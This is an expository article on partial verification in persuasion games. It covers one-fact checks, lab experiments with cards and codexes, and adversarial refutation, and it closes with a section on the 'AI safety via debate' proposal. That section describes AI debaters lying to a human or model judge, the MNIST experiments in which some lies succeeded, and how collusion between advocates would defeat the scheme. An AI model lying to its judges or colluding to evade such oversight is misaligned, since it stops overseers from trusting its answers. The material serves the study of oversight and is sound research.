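Harsh punishment also makes a scheme fragile. If a candidate honestly believes that his maths skill is 0.6 and the test shows 0.59, an employer who punishes every mismatch will treat him as worthless. If he names only the odds, the same score lowers the total she infers from 0.9 to 0.885. Naming the odds also helps if testing costs a little. If he truthfully stated both skills, the employer would learn nothing from a test and would be tempted to skip it. The odds reveal only how the skills compare, so she still has a reason to test.

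Carroll and Egorov extended this scheme to smooth payoffs in which the aspects are substitutes. Each set of probabilities that the speaker can name corresponds to a curve of states that starts at the worst state. The listener can tell from the checked aspect how far along the curve the speaker's state lies. For the programmer, the curves are straight lines along which the ratio of the two skills is constant.

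Their 2017 version also covers inexact tests. If every result is possible at every skill level, full learning is impossible. To be certain of an honest candidate's state after every possible result, the employer would have to be certain of it from the claim alone, before the test. She would then believe any claim, so candidates would exaggerate.

The employer can still come close to learning the truth with a noisy test. In the version with noise, the logarithms of each skill and of the test's error are normally distributed, except that a restriction on the skills rules out very lopsided candidates. The candidate wants a high expected total and reports each skill's share of his total. Suppose the logarithm of each skill has a variance of 1 before the restriction, and maths makes up two thirds of his total. With a perfect test, the employer would test maths 66.7 per cent of the time. She should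 test it 67 per cent of the time if the error variance is 0.01, and 70 per cent if it is 0.1. As the error shrinks to zero, her beliefs converge on the truth. Unlike with a perfect test, the correct odds depend on how uncertain she was about each skill beforehand.

### Misjudging what the speaker wants

The listener has to know what the speaker is trying to achieve. Suppose the employer thinks that the programmer cares about x + y, but his salary will depend on 2x + y. She uses the same scheme as before, and there is no upper limit on skills. If he names q as the probability of the maths test, his expected payoff is (1 + q)(x + y), so he wants q to be as high as possible while staying below 1. With skills of 0.6 and 0.3, he gets 1.5 by telling the truth and 1.71 by naming 0.9. She then usually gives the maths test, after which she infers a coding skill of about 0.07 instead of 0.3. If she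 had known his aim, she would have expected him to name 2x/(2x + y), which is 0.8, and he would have had no reason to lie.

The listener can be wrong about some features of the speaker's payoff and still learn everything. Full learning survives any increasing, concave change in that payoff, so she doesn't need to know how much he dislikes risk, as long as he doesn't enjoy it. His payoff can also depend on his true state, provided that what he gets from claiming a false state never exceeds both what he would get from honesty in his true state and what he would get from honesty in the state he claims.

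For example, a candidate with an inflated reputation may have to work harder to live up to it, while one who has understated his skills can put in less effort. Full learning remains possible if each unit of difference between reputation and skill is worth less to the candidate than a unit of salary. If it is worth more, strong candidates will pretend to be weak so that they can work less.

### When the listener sets the rewards

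Complements are a problem because the listener must take the speaker's payoff as given. In *Computational principal-agent problems*, Azar and Micali (2018) studied a listener who can design that payoff. Their speaker is more like a hired analyst than a job candidate, since he doesn't care which answer the listener believes and can look up data more easily than she can. She wants to know the value of some function of the data, checks one input herself, and pays him according to his answer and what she finds.

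If the function is a sum, one check is enough. Suppose the inputs are 0.6 and 0.3. The analyst reports a total, and the client picks one input at random, with equal probability, and tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads equals that input. The overall chance of heads is the average of the inputs, 0.45. The client treats half of the reported total as a forecast of heads and pays the analyst using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected reward for reporting the true probability.

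Azar and Micali use the Brier rule, under which a forecast of w when the true chance is v lowers the expected reward by 2(v − w)². An analyst who reports a total of 1.2 instead of 0.9 is forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.45, so his expected reward falls by 0.045. The client can multiply all the rewards by a large enough number that looking up the data is worth the analyst's effort. She learns the exact total, but not the individual inputs.

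This method doesn't work for a product. Azar and Micali proved that if the analyst reports only one number, no reward scheme gets him to report the exact product unless the client checks every input. But with two rounds of questions, the client can approximate any continuous function, including a product, as closely as she likes and still check only one input.

The second round relies on a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov, which implies that any continuous function of several inputs can be built from functions of one variable and addition. The analyst first reports the final answer, a sum of terms that each depend on an inner sum. The client picks a term at random and asks for its inner sum. She then checks one input, uses it to score the inner sum, and uses the inner sum to score the final answer.

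The analyst might distort the inner sum to make his first answer look better, so the listener has to make the reward for the second answer much larger than the reward for the first. With two inputs, inner functions that stay between −1 and 1, and a total squared error of at most 0.01 in the inner sums, the bound in the proof requires her to give the second score more than 12,000 times the weight of the first. An employer usually can't adjust a job candidate's rewards this way, because the candidate wants the job or the salary itself.

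### Limited penalties and fewer checks

In all these schemes, the listener checks one aspect of every report. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) asked how often she can skip the check. In their model, students take an exam at home and each reports a single number, his own score between 0 and 1. A teacher can retest some of them under supervision. She wants honesty to be every student's best choice whatever the others do, and no honest student may receive less than his true score.

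They propose a rule with a guaranteed grade γ. Students who report γ or less receive γ without a retest. A student who reports a higher score t faces a retest with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ),

where −ξ is the lowest grade the teacher can give. She gives this grade to anyone whose retest contradicts his report, and everyone else who reports more than γ receives the reported score. A liar then expects exactly γ, which he could have had by reporting a low score.

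Suppose all scores are equally likely, γ is 0.5 and the worst grade is 0. The teacher then has a 4/9 chance of retesting a student who reports 0.9, and she retests about 15 per cent of the class overall, but she overstates scores by 0.125 on average. If she could give a liar a grade of −1, she would need to retest only about 7 per cent. If she wanted every grade to be exact and could give nothing below 0, she would have to retest every student who reported a positive score. Meir and colleagues proved that no rule meeting their requirements does better on both accuracy and the number of retests than the best rule of this form.

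Noise makes this problem harder too, because a student may score below his report on a retest through bad luck, so the teacher can no longer treat every mismatch as a lie. Meir and colleagues use proper scoring rules to keep students honest in this case. These rules balance accuracy and retesting well on common distributions of scores, but they aren't necessarily optimal.

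## How people play when one fact can be checked

The theory assumes that speakers find the best lie available and that listeners allow for it correctly. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) used a card game based on Glazer and Rubinstein's two models to test how closely people match these assumptions.

### Two cards and a claim

The speaker gets an orange card and a blue card, each equally likely to show any number from 1 to 9. The hand is good if the numbers add up to at least 11. He tells the listener both numbers, truthfully or not, and she accepts or rejects the hand. He earns a point whenever she accepts. She earns a point if she accepts a good hand or rejects a bad one.

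The game had three versions. In one, the listener saw neither card. In another, she heard the claim and then picked a card to look at. In the third, the speaker picked the card she saw and, unlike in the speaker-shows model, also made a claim about both cards.

The players were 540 students at the University of Nottingham. Each played one version for 30 rounds, always in the same role, with partners redrawn each round from a group of 10 or 12. After each round, both players saw the true cards. A point was worth 50 pence, everyone also received £3, and a typical player earned about £13 in an hour and a half. In half of the sessions, a hand needed only 9 to be good, but the numbers below come from the sessions with a threshold of 11 unless stated otherwise. Burdea and colleagues dealt the same hands in all three versions, so luck with the cards can't explain the differences.

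Of the 81 possible hands, 36 are good, so a listener who sees nothing does best to reject everyone and is right 56 per cent of the time. If she instead accepts every speaker who can show a 7 or higher and rejects the rest, she wrongly accepts 12 hands: a 7 with a 1, 2 or 3, an 8 with a 1 or 2, and a 9 with a 1, each in either order. She wrongly rejects three: two 6s, and a 5 and a 6 in either order. That makes 15 errors, compared with 20 if the threshold is 6 and 16 if it is 8. Burdea and colleagues found 15 disjoint Ls among the hands, so no rule makes fewer errors, whoever picks the card. The benchmark is therefore 66 right decisions out of 81, or 81 per cent. In both versions with evidence, this is the outcome of one of many equilibria.

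Random checking does worse here. Suppose the listener checks a random card and accepts if the speaker claimed a good hand and described that card correctly. A speaker with any bad hand except two 1s can claim a total of 11 by lying about only one card, and the listener misses the lie half the time. There are 44 such hands, so if speakers always lie this way, she makes 44 × 1/2 = 22 errors on average.

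### What speakers claimed and showed

Speakers usually told the truth about good hands, 92 per cent of the time when the listener picked the card and 85 per cent when the speaker did. They described only about a fifth of their bad hands truthfully. They misstated a few more but still claimed a total below 11, so in all they admitted to nearly a quarter of their bad hands. Of the 96 speakers in these two versions, three never lied.

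Most liars exaggerated the lower card. When speakers had a bad hand with a 7 or higher in it, they reported the higher card truthfully and raised the lower one enough to make the hand look good in 79 per cent of their claims in the speaker-shows version. The share was 61 per cent in the listener-checks version, where the listener might look at the lower card.

Speakers with bad hands also tended to exaggerate as little as possible. They claimed a total of exactly 11 in 42 per cent of cases when the listener picked the card to check and in 35 per cent when they picked it themselves, but in only 22 per cent when the listener saw no card. A liar has fewer plausible claims when the listener will see a card. If his best card is a 6 and he plans to show it, claiming an 8 as well would look odd, so he can only say "6 and 5" or "6 and 6".

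Speakers spread their lies over fewer claims than the benchmark equilibrium requires, which made the lies easier to spot. In the listener-checks version, speakers claimed a total of exactly 11 in 459 rounds, and only 27 per cent of those hands were good. For example, if everyone who held a 7 with a 1, 2 or 3 said "7 and 4", only one in four speakers who made that claim and showed the 7 would have a good hand, and the listener would want to reject them all.

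The two versions differed most in which card the listener saw. Speakers who claimed a good hand and held two different cards showed the higher one 96 per cent of the time. Listeners who heard two different numbers checked the higher claim only 65 per cent of the time, and none did so every time. When a speaker held a 7 or higher, the listener therefore saw such a card 97 per cent of the time if the speaker chose and 66 per cent if the listener chose. Burdea and colleagues suggest that speakers were trying to persuade, which calls for the best card, while listeners were trying to catch liars, which seems to call for an unpredictable check. The listeners could more simply have used the claim to find the stronger card, just as the seller in Ball and Gao's model points to his best attribute by naming it.

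### What made listeners accept

When the speaker picked the card, its value mattered most. If the speaker claimed a good hand and hadn't visibly lied, listeners accepted the claim just over 40 per cent of the time when the card was a 6, about two thirds of the time when it was a 7, and almost always when it was an 8 or 9. The benchmark rule would have accepted every such claim when the card was 7 or higher and none when it was lower.

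When the listener picked the card, her decision depended mostly on whether it matched the claim. She caught a lie in 30 per cent of these checks and then rejected the hand 95 per cent of the time, which was sensible because only about a tenth of those hands were good. If the card matched, she usually accepted, even if it was low. Burdea and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the visible card raised the chance of acceptance by about 24 percentage points when the speaker picked it and 11 when the listener did. They estimate that a detected lie lowered the chance by 80 points when the listener picked the card. In an earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) ran a similar analysis without the first five rounds and found much the same pattern, so it doesn't come from beginners' confusion.

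For any visible card from 3 to 7, listeners accepted more often if they had picked it themselves. This makes sense because a card the speaker chose to show is nearly always his better one. But listeners didn't discount such cards enough. They would have done better to reject every 6 the speaker showed them.

### Why control over the check made little difference

Seeing one card helped listeners a great deal, and it hardly mattered who picked it:

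| Share of right decisions | No card seen | Listener picks | Speaker picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual listeners | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Best equilibrium | 56% | 81% | 81% |
| Best response to the actual speakers | 63% | 85% | 83% |

Without evidence, listeners did slightly worse than if they had rejected every speaker, even though the claims contained useful information. For example, 68 per cent of speakers who said "9 and 7" in that version had a good hand.

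The similar totals for the two versions with evidence hide different mistakes. Each version had 1,440 hands, and the acceptance rates that Burdea and colleagues report imply these numbers of errors:

| Hand | Number dealt | Errors under the benchmark rule | Errors when the listener picks | Errors when the speaker picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with a 7 or higher | 580 | 0 | 67 | 76 |
| Good, without one | 51 | 51 | 16 | 29 |
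| Bad, with a 7 or higher | 218 | 218 | 96 | 148 |
| Bad, without one | 591 | 0 | 135 | 82 |
| Total | 1,440 | 269 | 314 | 335 |

A speaker with an 8 and a 1 who says "8 and 3" is safe if he picks which card is checked, but the listener may catch him if she picks. Listeners who picked the card made 52 fewer errors on bad hands with a high card, but 53 more on bad hands without one. When a speaker with a 6 and a 2 says "6 and 5" and the listener chooses to check the 6, she accepts because she is pleased to find that he told the truth and overlooks how low the card is. If he picks the card and shows her the 6, she usually rejects him.

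The remaining advantage for listeners who picked the card is about 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This doesn't show that choosing the card is worthless. Players in the same group influence one another, so the statistical tests compare only eight pairs of groups, and a modest difference has to be very consistent to be statistically significant. With a threshold of 9, listeners were right 87 per cent of the time when they picked the card and 83 per cent when the speaker did, but this difference wasn't significant either.

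### The rule that would have worked best

Burdea and colleagues also calculated how other rules would have done against the claims and cards of the actual speakers:

| Who picks the card | Rule | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Accept a 7 or higher | 81.0% |
| Speaker | Accept a 7 or higher if he also claims a good hand | 82.2% |
| Speaker | Best response to each combination of card and claim | 82.7% |
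| Listener | Check at random, accept a 6 or higher | 75.2% |
| Listener | Check at random, accept if he claims a good hand and the card matches | 79.2% |
| Listener | The same, but require a claimed total of at least 12 | 82.0% |
| Listener | Check the higher claim, accept a 7 or higher | 81.7% |
| Listener | The same, but only if he claims a good hand and the card matches | 84.8% |
| Listener | Best response to each claim | 85.3% |

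In both versions, a listener who uses a threshold of 7 and pays attention to the claim comes within 1 per cent of the best possible result. The best responses also score slightly too well, because Burdea and colleagues derived them from the same rounds they used to score them. The extra conditions make no difference against speakers who lie as well as they can, since a speaker with a 7 or higher can always meet them. They help against real speakers because some admit to bad hands and some lie clumsily about their higher card.

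The other rules depend more on speakers' mistakes. The plain random check scores 79.2 per cent here but would fall to 73 per cent against the best liars. Requiring a total of 12 works only while liars keep claiming 11.

These calculations hold the speakers' behaviour fixed. The listeners couldn't bind themselves to a rule, so the experiment doesn't show how speakers would respond to a rule that the listener announced and had to follow. A wrong decision cost only 50 pence, and there were just two aspects, with known odds. There was no opponent to tell the listener which card the speaker had lied about, and in the versions with evidence, the speaker couldn't keep both cards hidden. A fixed threshold is as good as any lottery in this game, so it doesn't test whether people use random checks well when they need them. Burdea and colleagues point out that a habit of checking at random may still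 make sense, because it is necessary in some problems and does little harm in others.

### When a winning lie is hard to find

In the card game, a speaker only needs to add to find a lie that might work. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) studies speakers who find this harder. The listener in this model can't verify anything. She asks yes-or-no questions and announces a set of conditions, a "codex", that the answers must satisfy. Each condition requires a particular answer to one question if the speaker gives certain answers to others.

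In the model, the speaker starts from his true answers and gives them if they satisfy the codex. Otherwise he looks for a condition that they break, changes the answer that the condition requires him to change, and checks whether the result passes. If it doesn't, he goes back to the truth and tries another condition. A fully rational speaker would instead work out which answers pass.

The wording of the codex then matters as well as which answers pass. Suppose the listener wants people who have the same attitude to three scenarios. If she says "your second and third answers must match your first", everyone can see how to pass. But she can instead arrange the scenarios in a circle and say that whenever two neighbouring answers differ, the next answer must match the second of the two. The same answers pass, either all yes or all no. If a speaker's true answers are yes, no, no, the third and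 first differ, so the second must match the first, and following the codex leads him to yes, yes, no. Those answers also fail, and a speaker whose true answers they are would be led to no, yes, no. The six inconsistent sets of answers lead from one to the next and back to the start, which Glazer and Rubinstein call a "circle of lies".

Two unjustified states are linked if they differ in only one answer. A codex can let every justified speaker pass by telling the truth and stop everyone else if and only if each connected group of unjustified states contains a loop. This condition fails if the listener wants to accept only people who say yes to exactly one of three questions. Someone whose true answers are all no has no unjustified neighbour, because changing any one answer gives him exactly one yes. He can therefore learn how to win from any condition that catches him. In this example, no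 codex works even if the listener is willing to make some justified speakers lie.

To test the model, Glazer and Rubinstein recruited people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. Participants first stated on an online form whether they usually went to bed before midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. They could then enter a lottery for $100 if their answers to the same questions satisfied six conditions. The researchers told them to assume that no one could check the answers.

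Only two of the eight possible sets of answers passed. Three others led to a passing set under the model's procedure, and the remaining three led to a failing one. For example, someone who went to bed early, preferred chocolate cake and was born on an even day broke a condition that required the answer cheesecake, and switching to that answer gave him a passing set. If he was born on an odd day instead, he broke a condition that required the answer even, and his answers still failed after he made that change.

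| True answers | People | Gave answers that passed | Median time of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already pass | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| Lead to a passing set | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| Lead to a failing set | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

The ranking and the times both match the model's predictions. In the middle group, 68 per cent of those who passed gave the answers the conditions steered them to, although another set would also have passed. Under a second codex, with the same passing answers but different steering, the success rates were 88, 63 and 45 per cent. A third codex steered everyone whose true answers failed to another failing set. Of these people, 34 per cent still passed, compared with 81 per cent of those whose true answers would pass.

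The model predicts the actual pass rates less well. It predicts that everyone in the middle group will pass and no one in the last group will, but nearly half of the middle group failed and more than a third of the last group passed. Someone picking one of the eight sets at random would have passed a quarter of the time. Many people also gave their true answers even though these failed, including 34 per cent of the last group under the first codex. Glazer and Rubinstein have in mind speakers with little time and no expert advice, and a speaker with more of either could test all eight sets.

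## An opponent who chooses the fact to be checked

Now add a second advocate, an *opponent* who also knows the state but wants the listener to reject the request. In the case of the two witnesses, this could be a prosecutor who knows both testimonies. The listener can still check only one aspect, but she lets the opponent choose it:

1. The speaker reports the value of every aspect.
2. The opponent names one aspect.
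3. The listener checks it. She accepts if the reported state is justified and the check confirms the report. Otherwise she rejects.

The listener never errs under this rule. If the request is justified, the speaker tells the truth, and the check confirms his report whichever aspect the opponent names. If the request is unjustified, the speaker can win only by reporting a justified state. That report must be false in at least one aspect, so the opponent names that aspect and the check exposes the lie.

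The argument holds for any number of aspects and any set of justified states. The listener needs no lottery and doesn't have to know how likely each state is. She also has no reason to break the rule, because it always leads her to the decision she wants.

In some of the earlier problems, checking one fact didn't help the listener. Suppose a judge wants to release a suspect only if two testimonies agree, and each testimony has three possible values. She errs a third of the time whether or not she uses her check. If a prosecutor chooses which testimony she checks, she never errs. For example, if the lawyer says that both testimonies are 1 when the second is really 2, the prosecutor tells her to investigate the second witness.

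In the five-facts problem, where at least three facts must be favourable, the best rule with one check and no opponent errs about 26 per cent of the time. With an opponent, the speaker only has to name three of the five facts as favourable, and the opponent wins by disproving one of them. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this "mistake-free" debate in their 2001 paper but set it aside to study debates without such claims. In those debates, each side can only show one fact in its favour, and the best rule still errs in three of the 32 states.

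### Why the L-principle no longer applies

Under the L-principle, the errors in a justified state (i, j) and two unjustified states, (i, s) and (t, j), add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein's proof relies on the listener hearing only the speaker, which means she must respond to the same claim in the same way, whatever the true state is. After the claim (i, j), she can't be certain to check both the second aspect, which would expose a speaker in state (i, s), and the first, which would expose one in state (t, j).

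With an opponent, the check depends on the true state as well as on the claim. After the same claim, the opponent names the second aspect if the state is (i, s) and the first if it is (t, j). Each check is certain to happen in the state where the listener needs it, so all three errors are 0.

Without the check, the opponent would not help the listener. If the two advocates can only talk, they can make the same statements in every state, and they always want opposite things, so they play the same zero-sum game whatever the truth is. All equilibria of such a game give the speaker the same chance of acceptance, so justified and unjustified requests succeed equally often, as they did when the speaker talked alone. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) studies two informed senders with conflicting interests who can misreport at a cost that depends on the size of the lie, while the decision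 maker verifies nothing. Some equilibria in that model reveal everything, but Vaccari concludes that they are not plausible.

### Some fact or every step

How much an opponent helps depends on what the speaker has to establish. Suppose the request is justified if at least one of several facts holds. The speaker then names a fact that holds, and the listener checks it. A speaker with an unjustified request has no such fact to name, so the listener never errs and an opponent would not help.

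Now suppose the request is justified only if every one of n steps is sound, as in a proof or a chain of custody for a piece of evidence. No single sound step establishes this. Without an opponent, the listener hears the claim that all the steps are sound and has three kinds of response. Let r be the probability that she rejects the claim outright, a₀ the probability that she accepts it without a check, and aₖ the probability that she checks step k and accepts if it is sound. These add up to 1, and her error probability is

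r · p(A) + a₀ · p(R) + Σ aₖ · p(step k is sound but the claim is false).

This is a weighted average, so it can't be lower than the smallest of the numbers in it. Accepting without a check is never better than checking some step first, so we can ignore p(R). The lowest possible error is therefore the smaller of

- p(A), which she gets by rejecting everyone, and
- the lowest probability, over all the steps, that the step is sound while the claim is false.

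More elaborate rules don't help, because any unjustified speaker can say whatever the justified speaker says to get accepted, and passes whenever the listener checks one of his sound steps.

A faulty step always makes the claim false, so the probability that step k is sound while the claim is false equals p(R) minus the probability that step k is faulty. If the listener checks anything, she should check the step most likely to be faulty.

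For the employer who wants two good records, the formula gives 1/4, the same answer as the L-principle.

With an opponent, a claim that every step is sound becomes easy to check, because if any step fails, the opponent can prove it with one fact. The listener learns nothing from the speaker's report, since the only report that could win is that all the steps are sound. She could accept the claim unless the opponent points to a faulty step.

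In the five-facts problem, however, the listener needs both advocates. The listener does no better with the opponent alone than with the speaker alone, because the opponent would have to show that at least three facts are unfavourable, which is the same problem in reverse. When both take part, the speaker chooses *some* group of three facts, and the opponent tests the claim that *every* fact in it is favourable.

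### An argument with ten steps

Suppose an argument has ten steps and is sound with probability 1/2. Otherwise exactly one step is faulty, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so each step is faulty with probability 1/20.

A listener who checks one step and accepts the argument if that step is sound is wrong when the fault is in one of the other nine, which happens with probability 0.45. Rejecting every argument gives an error probability of 0.5, so 0.45 is the best she can do. She learns very little from the check, since finding a sound step raises the chance that the whole argument is sound only from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent.

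If an opponent who knows where the fault is picks the step, a sound step proves that the whole argument is sound, and her error is 0. To do as well without the opponent, she would have to check all ten steps:

| Who chooses | Steps checked | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 50% |
| The listener | 1 | 45% |
| The listener | 5 | 25% |
| The listener | 9 | 5% |
| The listener | 10 | 0 |
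| The opponent | 1 | 0 |

The gap grows with the length of the argument. If an argument has 100 steps and at most one fault, the probability of error is 49.5 per cent when the listener chooses the one step to check, and 0 when the opponent chooses it.

An opponent helps most when an unsound argument has a single fault and the listener has no idea where it is. This is also the hardest kind of problem for a listener on her own. When there are ten aspects and half of all requests are justified, her error is 0.45, and no other problem of that kind can be worse, because a random check guarantees an error of at most 0.45. If an unsound argument had five faulty steps in random places, a single check would expose it half the time, and her error would fall to 0.25. Her error would also be 0.25 if there were only one fault but she knew that half of all faults occurred in step 7, because she would check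 that step.

### What the opponent and the report must be like

The error of 0 depends on several assumptions, including that the opponent knows where the flaw is. An opponent who knew no more than the listener could only guess, and the error in the ten-step example would go back to 0.45.

The opponent must also want the listener to reject. If the speaker can pay the opponent to name a sound step, the listener accepts every unsound argument and errs half the time. She would do slightly better by ignoring the opponent and picking a step herself. She can't detect the collusion from the check, because an honest opponent can also name only sound steps when the argument is sound.

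The speaker has to give a complete report. Suppose the lawyer says only that the two testimonies differ, without saying what they are. If both are actually 1, the prosecutor can have the judge investigate either witness, but a single testimony of 1 doesn't contradict the lawyer. The rule works because the lawyer must say something like "1 and 2", which misreports one particular testimony.

The speaker must also give his report before the opponent chooses which aspect to check. Take the worker who needs two scores that add up to at least 1, and whose real scores are 0.7 and 0.1. If the opponent chose a job before hearing the report, the worker could tell the truth about that job and exaggerate his score on the other. He could claim 0.9 and 0.1 if the opponent chose the second job, or 0.7 and 0.3 if the opponent chose the first, and the check would not expose the lie.

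Finally, the check must be accurate. If it sometimes finds a fault in a sound step, the opponent will name the step where this mistake is most likely, and speakers with justified requests will lose. The listener must also be able to tell whether the complete report, if true, would justify the request. This is easy when the report has ten steps, but a report can be too long to read, so *AI safety via debate* (2018) spreads the exchange over many rounds.

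### How little the advocates need to prove

The idea that opposed interests can make up for scarce evidence is older than Glazer and Rubinstein's work on persuasion. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied a decision maker who hears in turn from several informed parties who can each prove little. They found that "surprisingly little provability" lets her learn the truth if the parties' interests conflict, because someone will always want to correct a mistaken conclusion. The 1992 version, *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, gives trials, lobbying and political debates as examples.

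Barton Lipman's *Language and Economics* (2002) later illustrated the result with a simple case in which a judge must work out how much damage a defendant has done, which could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. The plaintiff wants a high figure and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low figure and can disprove any single wrong figure, but can't prove the right one. The judge has time for two messages.

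If she ignores the plaintiff, who has no evidence and an incentive to exaggerate, and hears two pieces of evidence from the defendant, those pieces rule out only two figures. Lipman points out that in any equilibrium, she learns nothing more from at least one such pair, which leaves at least 998 possibilities.

If she instead lets the plaintiff name a figure and the defendant reply, she can learn the exact amount. She believes the plaintiff's figure unless the defendant refutes it, in which case she assumes the lowest possible damage. The plaintiff then does best to name the true figure, because the defendant would refute any exaggeration but can't refute the truth. She therefore learns more from one unsupported claim that the defendant has a chance to refute than from 500 pieces of evidence from the defendant alone.

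The judge learns a number here, so the method isn't limited to yes-or-no decisions. It also solves the problem Carroll and Egorov found with complementary skills, where one check can't keep every candidate honest. A rival who knows the candidate's skills and wants him to look worse would name the skill the candidate had exaggerated.

Lipman and Seppi's general rule is "believe unless refuted". Each party in turn can claim that a particular state is the true one and present evidence. The listener provisionally accepts the first claim. If a later party refutes the claim she currently accepts, she switches to that party's claim. She adopts the claim she holds after the last party has spoken.

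Some false claims are impossible to refute, so the rule needs a burden of proof. Suppose evidence can show profits that a firm made but can't rule out further hidden profits. If the true profit is 3 million, no evidence can refute a claim that it is 5 million. The listener therefore requires anyone who claims 5 million to show 5 million. A claim of 3 million when the truth is 5 million doesn't need this requirement, because another party can refute it by showing the rest.

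The main condition on the evidence is that whenever some evidence available in the true state refutes a false claim, some of the evidence that refutes it also meets the burden of proof for claiming the truth. Lipman notes that this holds if the state consists of several facts and each party can show any fixed number of them, including just one. A false claim about the state gets at least one fact wrong, and showing that fact refutes the claim.

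Under these conditions, every equilibrium among the parties leads the listener to the truth. Suppose she reached a false conclusion. Since interests conflict, at least one party would prefer her to reach the true one. On its turn, that party could refute whatever false claim was standing and state the truth, with evidence that met the burden of proof. No one could refute it afterwards. The party would gain by doing this, so the false conclusion can't be an equilibrium outcome.

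The listener doesn't have to know which party is on which side, as long as for any two conclusions, one party prefers the first and another prefers the second. This requirement is weaker than having an opponent who is known to want rejection, but every party may bring evidence, and the listener has to examine all of it. With one speaker and one known opponent, she examines only one fact.

Later work relies on payments instead of a conflict of interest. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give a condition on the evidence under which a planner who can make small payments can get the outcome she wants from at least three informed parties, whatever their preferences. Banerjee, Chen and Sun, in *Direct implementation with evidence*, sort lies by whether evidence can refute them and need only two parties. Their scheme also uses payments, but none are made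 in equilibrium.

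## One disputed step in AI debate

A single check can prevent every error when the speaker faces an informed opponent, but only if the speaker first puts a complete report on record. Some arguments are too long for anyone to write out. *AI safety via debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, addresses this problem. It proposes a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly because the reasoning is too long or too difficult. Two AI models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, and both learn from the result.

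The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may vary by setting.

### Narrowing the dispute

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the speaker says seven. It then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the opponent challenges a half with a wrong count. They repeat this until only one number is left:

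| Range in dispute | Speaker's count | Speaker's counts for the two halves | True counts | Opponent challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it isn't, and decides for the opponent. She only had to add small numbers and test one number. The speaker couldn't have avoided losing by giving different counts, because if a total is wrong, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must be wrong too.

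Each round halves the range, so 100 rounds would settle the same question for all numbers up to 2^100, or about 10^30 of them. No one could write a complete report, which would need a verdict on each number. The speaker instead starts with a summary and adds detail only where the opponent disputes it. The speaker still has to give the counts for both halves before the opponent chooses one, so it can't adjust them to suit the half that will be checked.

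A dispute about a proof can narrow in the same way. Suppose one model claims that the first mistake in a proof of several thousand pages is in Lemma 23.8. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition, and they continue until the disagreement is about a single inference that the judge can check. If that inference is sound, the first model can't move on to another lemma, because its claim was that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8.

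Irving and colleagues also proved a general result in which a program with limited time replaces the human judge. With optimal play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the example with primes, the opponent can be sure of challenging the right half only if it can count the primes itself.

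### A judge who sees a few pixels

Language models weren't good enough for such debates in 2018, so Irving and colleagues ran their first experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters then saw the whole picture. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't misreport.

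A search program with full access to the judge chose the debaters' moves, so the debaters were not trained models. In one version, the liar had to name its digit in advance, and the judge chose between the two named digits. The program tried all nine possible lies for each picture, and the honest debater lost if any of them worked. In the other version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

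| How the judge got its pixels | Accuracy with 4 pixels | Accuracy with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| From debaters, liar names no digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| From debaters, liar names its digit first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, more than two thirds of the total gain came from making the liar name its digit. An honest debater who knows which digit the liar has named only has to show pixels that distinguish it from the true one.

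In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because the rules let debaters show only non-black pixels. An honest debater with a 5 couldn't show the gap where an 8 would have had ink. In the speaker-shows model, too, a speaker may be able to prove that something is there but not that it is missing. The experiment shows that opposed debaters can choose more useful evidence than random selection would provide. It doesn't test whether debate narrows a dispute, since the debaters made no claims beyond the digit.

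A second game came closer to that. On a website, two people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, before a judge who couldn't see it. They could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel. If one player claimed that a pixel was green and the other knew it wasn't, the other could reveal it and win. Not revealing it amounted to conceding the claim, so the option to reveal one pixel could support many claims even if nobody used it. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play, but they only played it informally.

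### What differs from one-fact persuasion

| | One speaker | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the fact or step | The speaker or the listener | The opponent, by narrowing the dispute |
| What is on record | One piece of evidence, or a claim about every aspect | A summary, with details only where the opponent challenges it |
| What a detected lie costs | Nothing, if the truth would also have failed | A debate that an honest answer might have won |
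| Who is committed | The listener, if she can bind herself to a rule | The debaters to their earlier statements, and the judge to her instructions |

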